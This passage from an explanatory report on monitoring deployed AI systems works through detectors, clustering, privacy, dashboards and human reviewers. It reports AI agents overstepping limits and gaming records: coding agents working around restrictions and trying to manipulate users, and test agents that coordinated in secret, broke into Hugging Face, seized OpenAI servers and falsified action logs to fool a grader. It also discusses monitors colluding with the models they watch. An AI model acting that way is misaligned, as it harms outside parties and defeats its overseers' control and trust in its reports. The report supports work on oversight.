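| METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations | Newer models seem to save users more time |

Anthropic itself studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026 to learn how people direct a coding agent. All four studies were about how people use Claude, not how often it does something unsafe. Stanford's study did find that people were most likely to bring consequential work to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, especially on law or money, so mistakes in that guidance could be serious.

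The Oxford result should be read with more caution than its sample size suggests. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) notes that the 2024 accuracy tests covered conversation topics, not judgements about users' emotions or the model's behaviour. METR did compare Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take with known times from an earlier study, and found a correlation.

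The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it suspected the wording had caused this problem. The mismatch would probably be bigger for an insurer, since few conversations in either collection are about insurance claims. The insurer would have to test its questions on its own sessions and have someone check the answers against the original sessions.

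### When cluster names mislead

A cluster's name can make its contents sound worse than they are. Clio's instructions slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This helps analysts notice real harm, but Anthropic says it can also lead to ordinary agreement with a user being labelled "uncritical sycophancy". A name may also reflect the most worrying conversations in the cluster instead of the typical ones.

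The wording of the question can cause the same problem. If the insurer asked "What did the assistant do wrong?" about every session, the model would report a mistake in nearly all 100,000. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable".

A cluster's name can also hide harm. Tamkin and colleagues warn that a broad label on a varied cluster may obscure an important part of it. For example, the name "Explain decisions on rejected claims" would be accurate but wouldn't show that a few customers in the cluster got the wrong deadline.

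The size of a cluster does not reliably measure how common a problem is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and small differences in wording can split one topic across several clusters. About 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic, but each conversation goes into only one cluster. Anthropic therefore recommends using clusters to understand what kinds of problems exist, and classifiers with fixed categories to count them.

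### Would the 32 sessions form a cluster?

Suppose all 32 unsafe claims sessions in a day involve the wrong appeal deadline. If the insurer groups sessions by customers' questions, these 32 will look like every other session about a rejected claim. If it groups them by the assistant's answers, the summaries will mention a missed deadline, but so will the summaries for customers who really missed theirs. The model writing the summaries can distinguish the two cases only if it also has the rejection date.

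Even if the summaries do describe the mistake, *k*-means may not separate these sessions from the rest. The algorithm tries to minimise the total squared distance between sessions and their centres. Giving a group of *a* sessions its own centre, separate from *b* others, reduces the total by

*ab* / (*a* + *b*) × *D*²

where *D* is the distance between the two groups' average positions. For 32 sessions among 10,000, the reduction is about 32 × *D*². Splitting the other 9,968 into two equal halves a distance *d* apart would reduce the total by 2,492 × *d*². The 32 sessions would have to be about nine times as far from the rest as the two halves are from each other before separating them became the better choice. With only a few clusters, the algorithm will probably separate car claims from home claims instead.

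Smaller clusters make the fault easier to find. In a cluster of 100, separating 32 unusual sessions from 68 ordinary ones reduces the total by about 22 × *D*², while halving an ordinary cluster of 100 reduces it by 25 × *d*². *D* therefore needs to be only slightly larger than *d* for the unusual sessions to be separated first. But a group of 32 may be too small to keep. Anthropic does not publish Clio's minimum, but if the insurer's is 50 sessions, the group would be dropped.

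| The 32 unsafe sessions | How the insurer groups sessions | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the same fault | By what the customer asked | Hidden among ordinary questions |
| 32 unrelated faults | By what the assistant did | Scattered, about one for every three clusters of 100 |
| All the same fault | By what the assistant did, with a minimum of 50 | The software drops the group or merges it with another |
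| All the same fault | The same, but using a week's sessions | 224 unsafe sessions, enough for a visible cluster |
| All the same fault | By what the assistant did, with no minimum | A visible cluster after one day |

The insurer could also cluster only the claims sessions that its detector has marked, about 22% of which are unsafe. That would make known kinds of harm much easier to group, but the detector may have missed sessions with an unlisted fault.

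### Privacy against detail

Designers set minimum group sizes to hide small groups, because a description of a few conversations could identify the people in them. Tamkin and colleagues used a model to look for private information at each stage of processing 5,000 conversations. It found some in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

Other researchers doubt that these protections would withstand a deliberate attack. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered private medical facts from up to 65% of invented conversations in a local copy of Clio. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. It also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the clusters in the outside studies, and they couldn't. Annamalai and colleagues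 reply that this audit assumed a weaker attacker than their own study did.

The Imperial researchers linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. This identified no individual, but Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially. Larger minimums would delay the discovery of rare faults. At 32 cases a day, the insurer would pass a minimum of 50 on the second day but would not reach 500 until the 16th, when 512 customers would have the wrong deadline.

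*Urania* (2025) describes a similar system that uses differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one conversation can affect the published result. In the simplest version, including a conversation can multiply the probability of any result by at most *e*^ε, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, the probability can rise by at most about 11%. This protects customers no matter what an attacker knows, but it also prevents a single disastrous session from reliably showing up in the results.

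For its own safety investigations, Anthropic turns off both the minimum cluster sizes and the check for private information. A small number of authorised staff can then trace a cluster back to individual accounts. An insurer that did the same could find the wrong deadlines on the first day, but its safety staff could also connect the summaries to named customers and their claims.

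## How well monitoring works in practice

Most figures so far describe one part of a monitoring system, such as a detector's error rates or the accuracy of a set of clusters. An operator also needs to know whether the whole system, running on live traffic, catches problems in time to fix them. Few people have published evidence on this.

Of the 94 sources Naveed and colleagues examined, 16 reported on how practitioners monitor AI systems and had no method or tool to test. The other 78 contained the following evidence.

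| Evidence that the method or tool works | Academic publications | Other sources | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Test on stored data, or a controlled user study | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Test in live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |

Nearly all of the "other sources" are preprints or the websites of monitoring tools. Some of the websites give usage figures instead of test results. Coralogix claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and Superwise claims to have monitored more than 10 billion model outputs. These figures suggest that the products sell and can handle heavy traffic, but they don't measure how well the products detect unsafe sessions. Sentry's claim of 20–30% faster incident resolution is more relevant to buyers, but without a formal evaluation, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the tool.

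The evidence is weakest for generative AI systems like the insurer's assistant. Of the 50 sources that cover such systems, 33 are tool websites and only four are academic publications.

The 45 methods and tools with no reported evaluation may still work. Naveed and colleagues relied on what each source reported and didn't try the tools themselves, and companies may have test results that they don't publish on their product websites. The review also left out methods that had run only on benchmarks, which excludes much of the laboratory research on detectors, and websites whose terms restrict research use or comparisons with competitors. The vendors behind those sites may be the least keen on independent testing. So 45 out of 78 is a poor estimate of the share of all products that nobody has tested, though it still gives buyers good reason to ask vendors for test results.

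Existing tests mostly measured accuracy, speed and data quality. Researchers rarely measured whether monitoring helped an operator's staff or business, and only two of the 78 sources reported a user study.

Coverage was incomplete too. Naveed and colleagues divide an AI system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the steps an agent takes, the servers, and the application where people use the results. No source covered all five, and only eight covered four. These gaps matter less if a system has no agents, and so only four layers, or if an operator combines several tools. But the tools need to share identifiers, or engineers will struggle to follow a fault from one layer to the next. In the burst-pipe case, two unconnected tools would have shown a proxy with no errors and a model that gave a dangerous answer. Tracing a problem to its cause was the most common difficulty in the review,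 appearing in 31 sources.

### How to test a monitor

The most direct way for an operator to test its own monitoring is to plant unsafe cases and count how many the monitor catches. Naveed and colleagues recommend introducing corrupted data, server failures and incorrect tool use, as well as combinations of faults in different layers.

The insurer could run the burst-pipe conversation through a test copy of its system, with the proxy set to drop the second message. Engineers should start the conversation from the customer's end, because giving the detector a finished transcript with all three messages would show whether it recognises bad advice, but not whether the insurer's records contain what it needs. They should label the test sessions so that nobody counts them as real harm, and hide the labels from the people who review alarms.

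If the insurer planted 40 cases and the detector marked 36, the detector's measured sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 77% to 96%. The larger uncertainty is whether real failures resemble the planted ones. Engineers can plant only faults they have thought of, and nobody at the insurer had thought of a wrong appeal deadline. Tests with planted cases therefore tend to overestimate sensitivity.

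Blind review can find faults that nobody planted. Reviewers read flagged and unflagged sessions without knowing which are which, because they may read a session less carefully if they know the detector passed it. Random reading is slow when harm is rare, as the earlier calculations showed. Naveed and colleagues also suggest linking a selection of flagged and unflagged cases to evidence that arrives later, such as user feedback or expert review. The insurer could use complaints, reopened claims and corrected payments. The £240 payment would probably be discovered this way, though perhaps weeks late and only if the customer noticed the missing money.

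Detection time depends on when the measurement starts and ends. It could run from the first unsafe action until the alarm goes off, a person reads the alarm, someone understands it, or the unsafe behaviour stops. A vendor might quote the time to the alarm, but customers remain at risk until the behaviour stops. An average over past incidents is also too optimistic, because it leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered yet. Engineers can avoid this problem by planting test cases, since they know when each one began and can count those the monitor never detected.

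Coverage is the share of the organisation's AI use that the monitor reads, and it depends on what the organisation counts as AI use. The insurer could truthfully report that it monitors 100% of its assistant's sessions and still miss every chatbot its staff use on personal accounts. A coverage figure means little until the insurer has a list of every place where its staff and software use AI.

The last test is whether an alarm leads to action. Naveed and colleagues suggest recording whether the response solved the problem, how long recovery took, whether the problem returned and whether the response caused problems elsewhere.

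These measures combine. Suppose the insurer records enough text to judge 95% of its sessions, and its detector marks 90% of the unsafe ones among them. Reviewers recognise 80% of the marked unsafe sessions as unsafe, and the operator acts in time on 70% of those. If each share is the same whatever happened at the stage before, monitoring limits the harm in

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 48%

of unsafe sessions, or about 24 of the 50 each day. Raising the detector's sensitivity from 90% to 99% would add only two or three sessions to that. Acting in time on 90% of confirmed cases instead of 70% would add about seven.

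Test results also go out of date. Naveed and colleagues advise operators to review thresholds and alerts after any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the operator's policies. For the insurer, these changes include updates from the model's provider.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful model, at its maximum reasoning setting. It received everything the agent saw and did, including tool calls and written reasoning. The more serious cases went to a person for review within 30 minutes. OpenAI said the system covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that most of the rest came from custom or local set-ups.

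The technology news site IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI had run the system for five months and monitored tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of what an agent did during a task. OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed the conversations that triggered a moderate-severity alert. There were about 1,000 of these, or about seven a day, which is few enough for people to read. If each conversation counts as one trajectory, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 trajectories produced such an alert. The rate in ordinary work was lower, because many of the alerts came from staff deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour.

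No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which is for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming (a model pursuing hidden aims). OpenAI had also detected no real sabotage and no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The monitor did catch agents working around restrictions, trying to upload files to the public internet, and writing text meant to manipulate the user into running commands. OpenAI said its models can be too eager to complete a task when something stands in the way.

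The record doesn't always make clear why an agent behaved as it did. One agent received the same question about the time hundreds of times, and its replies eventually included instructions to delete files. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at manipulation, while a critic thought the agent was trying to make the messages stop. The monitor's alert would be correct either way, but what OpenAI needed to fix would depend on the cause.

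OpenAI's strongest evidence that the monitor works is a comparison with employee reports. According to IT Brief Australia, the monitor flagged every interaction that staff had separately reported, and found others that they had not. This shows that the monitor is at least as good as relying on staff to notice problems. It doesn't show what share of all problems the monitor catches, because employees probably report the most obvious ones. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of reports. If staff had reported 30 cases, for example, the monitor could have flagged all of them and still miss up to about 10% of similar cases.

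Another critic called employee reports a low bar and asked how OpenAI tests the monitor against deliberate evasion. An OpenAI researcher replied that the model would first have to plan the evasion, and that its written reasoning would currently probably reveal the plan. He added that such testing was now a high priority. His reply is reasonable for today's models, but it depends on models continuing to write down their plans.

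The main limit OpenAI admits is that the monitor reviews actions only after the agent has taken them. OpenAI hopes a faster version could eventually check actions beforehand.

### Using a model to watch its own kind

Critics also objected that the monitor is itself an OpenAI model, even though OpenAI monitors its agents because it can't fully trust its models. If a model began to scheme, another copy of it acting as the monitor might deliberately not report it.

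The OpenAI researcher agreed that this was a concern and said the company should test for it. He gave two reasons for using the most powerful model anyway. First, the misbehaviour OpenAI sees is mostly agents fixating on finishing the task, or seeming to, which would not obviously lead a monitor to protect the agent. Second, OpenAI checks each trajectory several times with different monitors, some of them older models.

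Older models help, but probably less than you would expect from their number. Companies often train one model on the outputs of another, and a critic pointed out that a small model made this way could inherit the larger one's faults. Two models from the same company might also miss the same problem without any scheming. If both had learned that working around a broken tool is good problem-solving, neither would flag it. A monitor from another company would be more independent, but OpenAI would have to give that company access to its internal code. The insurer could switch to another company's monitor more easily, if its contracts allow it to send customers' messages to a second provider.

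Models may behave differently when they detect monitoring, so a monitoring record with few alerts is weaker evidence of how they would behave without it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit security flaws. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet. The timeline in OpenAI's technical report on the incident is detailed enough to compare what the agents did with what the company noticed.

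| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 to 26 May | Began leaving each other messages, and reached the internet | An internal team observed both around 26 May | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board |
| 26 June to 4 July | Took administrator control of a shared software service | A security tool raised an alert on 27 June | On-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it need not stop |
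| 4 to 5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | A monitoring system raised an alert on 5 July | Staff took the service offline and fixed known flaws; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 to 13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Detected suspicious activity only on 19 July | Contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's own systems | A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC | Staff began stopping the test at 17:37 UTC |

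OpenAI detected the agents on 19 July, about eleven and a half days after they returned to the internet early on 8 July and a little over eight days after their first success against Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. By then the intrusion had been over for six days, and Hugging Face had announced it publicly. The alert was about the agents' activity inside OpenAI. Staff connected it to the intrusion the next day, when they found Hugging Face's credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere.

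#### Alarms that did not stop the test

Better detectors might not have shortened the eight-day delay much, because OpenAI already had an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion. Responders even worked out that the agents were using the software service as a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

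The agents' task in ExploitGym is to hack things, so an alert about suspicious network activity may have looked like part of the test. Stopping that run might not have prevented the intrusion, because the agents used a different flaw in July. But it would have given staff more time to investigate the message board, which the agents set up again when the tests resumed.

The response on 19 July was much better but still took more than five hours. Between the alert and the first attempt to stop the test, the agents read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys and gained full control of one of OpenAI's servers. Measuring detection time only up to the alert would miss all of this.

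OpenAI has since changed its rules and now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity. The most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, which would no longer be a sufficient reason. If these deadlines had applied on 19 July, the test would have stopped by about 13:03, more than an hour and a half before the agents read the passwords and keys.

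This rule is practical only if severe alerts are rare. The insurer's first detector raises about 1,045 alarms a day, and pausing the assistant for each one would effectively switch it off. The insurer could reserve the rule for a few kinds of events, such as an agent gaining access to another company's systems.

#### What the monitor did not cover

OpenAI had been monitoring agents' written reasoning for months before the intrusion, mainly in internal coding work. The monitor covered 99.9% of that work, but the intrusion happened in a different kind of work. OpenAI now aims to extend this monitoring to every workload in which a model has tools.

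After the incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning from millions of past training and evaluation runs. In one training run that contributed to the main model behind the intrusion, the model had probed systems outside its task in a growing share of attempts as training went on. OpenAI's records contained this evidence, so it had observability in the sense used earlier, but it did not have enough monitoring.

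The trouble was also concentrated where OpenAI could have watched more closely. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of them may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part in these discussions. An operator could use patterns like these to decide what to check first. For example, the insurer might look more closely at sessions in which a tool keeps failing or the customer wants something the assistant can't provide.

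OpenAI says its current monitor would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the intrusion. In preliminary experiments, another model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run tested. These results count somewhat against the worry that models would protect other models. But an incident is easier to detect when you already know what happened, and OpenAI says hindsight improved its searches. A fairer test would use incidents the monitor's designers had never studied and count the false alarms on ordinary runs. Staff would also have to act on the page, and they did not act on the alert in June.

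The July failures are weak evidence of how often OpenAI's products misbehave for customers. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, using the instructions and surrounding software from its released products could make attempts to compromise other systems more than 100 times rarer.

#### The independent investigation

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

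OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If there were 50,000, about one in 40 used the board, and a person reading 200 random transcripts could have expected to find about five of these agents. The agents also described their plans openly in their reasoning, so even modest sampling would probably have caught them. The insurer's 50 unsafe sessions among 100,000 are far harder to find.

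Transcripts can be inaccurate, however. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had made the record of an action differ from what they actually did. The changes were all small. The agents were trying to fool the software that scored the test, and in the cases the investigators saw, their reasoning never mentioned fooling people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. The two findings may concern different records or different attempts. Either finding is a reason for operators to keep the record with separate software that the agent can't reach.

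The investigators had access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, but they write that the report notes any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine how OpenAI detected or investigated the incident, so the dates of its internal alerts and the explanations for its decisions come from the company's own account.

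## What a safety dashboard shows its operators

OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion and decided the test did not need to stop. To make such decisions well, the person on duty needs to know quickly how serious an alarm is and what else is going wrong. Operators usually get this information from a dashboard, a screen of figures and charts that software updates as new records arrive.

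### The parts of a dashboard

The insurer's dashboard might have seven parts, each of which helps with a different decision.

| Part | What it shows | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current status | Whether the assistant is within its limits | Keep it running, restrict it or stop it |
| Trend | Estimated unsafe sessions per 10,000, day by day | Investigate a change or wait for more data |
| Alarms by severity | Possible dangers to life, listed apart from payment errors | Whom to call, and how soon |
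| Breakdown by group | Claims and general enquiries separately | Which function to hand back to human staff |
| Review queue | The number of unread alarms and the age of the oldest | Add reviewers or change the threshold |
| Links to traces | Each step of the session behind an alarm | Whether the alarm is right, and what to repair |
| Monitoring coverage | The share of sessions that software recorded and checked | How far to trust the rest of the dashboard |

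Operators see a dashboard only when they open it, so an alarm about danger to life should also reach the person on duty by phone, since they may be doing something else.

Commercial products include some of these parts. In March 2024, Microsoft listed the safety metrics that customers of its hosted AI models could view, including the number and share of requests that the content filters blocked, the categories of harm, and the severity of the content. According to Microsoft's documentation, the severity chart also counts content that the filters flagged but did not block. Another pane lists users whose behaviour led to blocked content, which helps an operator find the source of abuse.

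If the block rate halves overnight, users may be behaving better, or the filter may have stopped working. The documentation also lists only four categories of harm (hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence), and none of them covers an insurance payment of £240 instead of £2,400. An insurer would need its own detectors for the harms it is most likely to cause.

Sentry, which sells software for finding faults in programs, describes three ready-made views for AI agents. The first is an overview of the number of runs, how long they took and how many model and tool calls they made. The second shows the cost and speed of each model, and the third shows the errors and speed of each tool. The £240 payment would appear in the overview as a normal run, although Sentry presents that view as a way to check that everything is functioning. Even the metrics that Sentry calls "quality" concern tool use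 and the efficient use of tokens.

Engineers could still use the same software to break down safety results, because it can group records by any label they attach. Sentry's example groups them by the customer's pricing plan, and the chart shows that users on the free plan consume 60% of the AI budget. The insurer could label each session as a claim or a general enquiry, attach its detectors' results, and compare those results between the two types of session.

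### From many signals to one colour

Managers and on-call staff often want a single colour at the top of the page. Suppose the insurer's dashboard shows green below 10 unsafe sessions per 10,000, amber from 10 and red from 30, and the insurer's estimates are exactly right. The colour then depends on how the software combines the two groups.

| Rule | Unsafe sessions per 10,000 | Colour | What the colour hides |
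| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate over all sessions | 5 | Green | Claims are more than six times as dangerous as the average |
| Plain average of the two groups' rates | 17 | Amber | Which group is worse, and how many people use each |
| Rate in the worst group | 32 | Red | Any change in general enquiries |

The rate over all sessions can hide a problem in a small group. If the claims rate doubled to 64 per 10,000, the overall rate would rise only to 8.2, and the status would stay green. The worst-group rate can miss problems in larger groups. If the unsafe rate for general enquiries doubled, there would be 18 more unsafe sessions a day, but the worst-group rate would not change.

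A worst-group rule also becomes unreliable if the operator divides the traffic too finely. If the insurer had 100 groups of 1,000 sessions each day, all with the same true rate of 5 per 10,000, at least one group would have three or more unsafe sessions (at least 30 per 10,000) on about three days in four. The status would therefore usually be red by chance alone. Using a week's sessions for each group almost eliminates the problem but delays the warning. Checking groups separately is still worthwhile, and Naveed and colleagues found that it received less attention in their sources than simpler methods such as comparing a figure with a fixed threshold.

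None of these rules distinguishes an underpaid claim from advice that could electrocute someone. An operator can give each unsafe session points for severity, but the choice of points can then determine the result. In this example, the insurer has sorted its 50 unsafe sessions into three levels of severity.

| | Claims | General enquiries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of money that the customer can recover | 24 | 16 |
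| Lasting financial loss | 7 | 0 |
| Danger to life | 1 | 2 |
| Total if the levels count 1, 10 and 100 points | 194 | 216 |
| Total if the levels count 1, 2 and 3 points | 41 | 22 |

General enquiries are the bigger problem under the steeper weights, while claims are under the flatter ones. Neither set is wrong, since the choice depends on how many underpaid customers the insurer considers as bad as one customer in mortal danger. The steeper weights also make the total unstable, because three sessions account for 300 of the 410 points. A day with two such sessions instead of three would look like an improvement of almost a quarter. Danger to life is probably better shown as a separate count than as part of a total.

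The status may also have to combine signals of different kinds, such as outages, the unsafe rate and the length of the review queue. Averaging them can hide one emergency among nine healthy signals. If the software instead shows red whenever any signal is red, and each of ten independent signals gives a false red one day in 20, the page will show a false red on about 40% of days. A sensible compromise is to let a few conditions turn the page red on their own, such as an unread alarm about danger to life, and to show everything else separately. The cause should appear beside the colour, as in "Red: claims, 32 per 10,000", which also helps operators who can't tell red from green.

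### When missing data looks like safety

Suppose a software update at midnight stops the claims records from reaching the dashboard, while records of general enquiries still arrive. The dashboard now has 18 unsafe sessions among 90,000, so the overall rate falls from 5 to 2 per 10,000. The worst-group rate falls from 32 to 2 per 10,000 and its colour changes from red to green, even though the assistant is as dangerous as it was the day before.

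A shortage of reviewers can have the same effect. The insurer's second detector leaves about 90 alarms a day, of which 40 are correct, and three reviewers can read them all. If one reviewer is away for a five-day week, the other two will read 60 alarms a day and confirm about 27 unsafe sessions. A chart of confirmed cases would show a drop of a third, but the queue would grow by 30 unread alarms a day. By the end of the week it would hold 150, including about 67 real cases. An operator who can see the age of the oldest unread alarm is less likely to mistake the drop in confirmed cases for an improvement in safety.

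The display should treat "no data" as a separate state from "no problems". When the claims records stop, the claims panel should turn grey and show the time of the last record. The chart should show a gap for the missing period, because a line that drops to zero looks like good news. The overall status should change to "unknown" instead of being calculated from the remaining data.

The software needs a separate count of sessions to detect missing records, because it can't detect them from the records it has. The insurer's web servers provide that count. If they count 10,000 claims sessions and the detector has scored none, coverage of claims is 0%. The software also needs to break coverage down by group, because the overall figure would be 90%, which many operators might accept.

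A detector can receive every session and still not work, for example because an update renamed the field it searches. Counting records won't reveal this. To catch it, engineers can send a test session every hour that should always trigger an alarm, and have separate software alert somebody if the alarm doesn't arrive.

Deliberate sampling also leaves sessions unchecked. Microsoft claims that the dashboard in Foundry, its service for building AI applications, gives real-time insights into safety and enables "rapid issue resolution". But according to the same documentation, the system evaluates the quality and safety of live traffic "at a sampled rate". If the insurer checked a random tenth of its general enquiries, even a perfect detector would find no unsafe sessions on about one day in six. On those days the panel should show "0 found in 9,000 checked", because a bare zero suggests that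 none of the 90,000 sessions were unsafe.

A dashboard can also omit whole systems. Microsoft advertises a single view of cost, performance, alerts and the results of simulated attacks across a company's "entire agent fleet", including agents built on other companies' platforms. Teams add agents by registering them, so an unregistered agent could be missing without any sign of it on the screen.

### The people who watch

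Even a complete and accurate dashboard depends on somebody paying attention to it. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to take alarms less seriously after too many false ones. This is partly reasonable, since only 4.3% of the first detector's alarms are right. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be correct 95.7% of the time, but would miss every unsafe session the detector had found. Poor alerts and thresholds were a difficulty in 15 of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed. A single fault can also set off many alarms. If a bad update causes 40 similar errors, one entry with 40 examples would serve reviewers better than 40 entries.

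Security teams have dealt with false alarms for longer than operators of AI systems have. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a figure of 71% for the share of staff in security operations centres who experience burnout, though it doesn't show how much of the burnout comes from false alarms. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) calculates that checking every packet of data on a network, with typical false-alarm rates and traffic volumes from 2011, would require more than 37,000 analysts on each shift. No company would hire that many, and Srikumar and Nguyen note that security teams turned to sampling and to concentrating on the riskiest systems.

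People who approve an agent's actions one at a time face a similar problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention. It also discusses automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and anchoring bias, which makes people more likely to agree with a system if they learn its decision before forming their own. To reduce anchoring, the insurer could have reviewers record a verdict before the screen shows the AI judge's reasons. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that people making high-stakes decisions write down their reasons in their own words. Both measures would slow reviewers down, so the insurer might use them only for the most serious alarms.

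#### Experiments on overseeing AI agents

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well 36 people oversaw a coding agent. Each participant worked on several programming tasks in which the agent wrote correct code, introduced a defect that made an automatic check fail, or introduced a defect that passed every check. Participants readily noticed the defects that failed a check, but often missed those that passed while feeling highly confident. They tended to run generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and some found evidence of it but misread it.

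The £240 payment is a silent defect of this kind. A dashboard that shows the amount paid next to the amount approved can prompt a better check than a generic search of the trace for errors.

More detail does not necessarily help people catch an agent's mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, participants could watch the agent live and read a log of its steps, but 16 of 31 completed tasks still ended with a wrong result. One participant ordering food believed a log entry that recorded three items added to the cart, although the browser showed only two.

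The second study compared three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread between results). Their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance with 12 people. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. An operator who judged a new dashboard by its users' speed and confidence could therefore adopt one that made them no better at finding mistakes.

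#### How far the results transfer

The participants in these experiments checked short tasks, many of which contained errors. Someone who watched the insurer's live sessions at one a minute would see an unsafe one about every 33 hours, or roughly once every four working days. Staying alert for rare events over long periods, which psychologists call vigilance, is a different skill from examining one suspicious program. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described checking an agent's work at first, then handing the work over completely once the agent seemed to be doing a good job. Months of successful sessions would probably have a similar effect on the insurer's staff.

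Experiments with security alerts are closer to a reviewer's job, but they too usually involve a higher share of real cases than the job does. *Cry Wolf* (2020) describes one in which 51 people each sorted 50 alerts into true and false alarms. One group had 25 real alerts and the other had seven, while 50 alarms from the insurer's first detector would include about two real ones. Half of the participants finished within 15.6 minutes, or about 19 seconds per alert, and none had more alerts to read the next day.

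*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that most research on human oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. The insurer should not expect its reviewers to miss the same share of errors as the participants in any of these studies. Its reviewers have an advantage because they look at a case after an alarm has signaled that something may be wrong. The tendency to look less closely when nothing seems to have failed is more likely to apply to them, since it appeared both in interviews about everyday use and in a controlled experiment. The insurer can measure how many errors its own reviewers miss by adding planted cases to their queue throughout the year.

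### Staffing and the person in charge

The review by Naveed and colleagues shows how software and people divide the work at each stage of monitoring.

| Stage | Mostly automatic | Partly or mostly done by people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Define | | Choosing what to measure; setting baselines and thresholds |
| Observe | Intercepting requests and replies | Adding the code that records traces |
| Detect | Most tests, rules and AI judges | |
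| Notify | Alerts | Reports; dashboards, which are mostly manual |
| Analyse | | Reading traces, examining groups, finding causes |
| Respond | Blocking forbidden content | Some retraining of models |

Alarms are easier to produce than to deal with. An engineer can add a detector in an afternoon, but someone will have to spend time on every alarm it raises for as long as it runs. Naveed and colleagues warn that adding monitors, or making them more sensitive, often creates more investigative work without improving the response.

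If the assistant runs seven days a week and the staff work five, keeping three reviewers on duty takes at least five people, before allowing for holidays and illness. Keeping one person on call at all hours takes 168 hours a week, or the working time of more than four people. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that reviewers need expertise in the field as well as skill at sorting alerts, because they may have to decide whether an agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory.

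Accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review an AI system will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%, about a third more. An operator who compared only their accuracy could underestimate the cost of staff.

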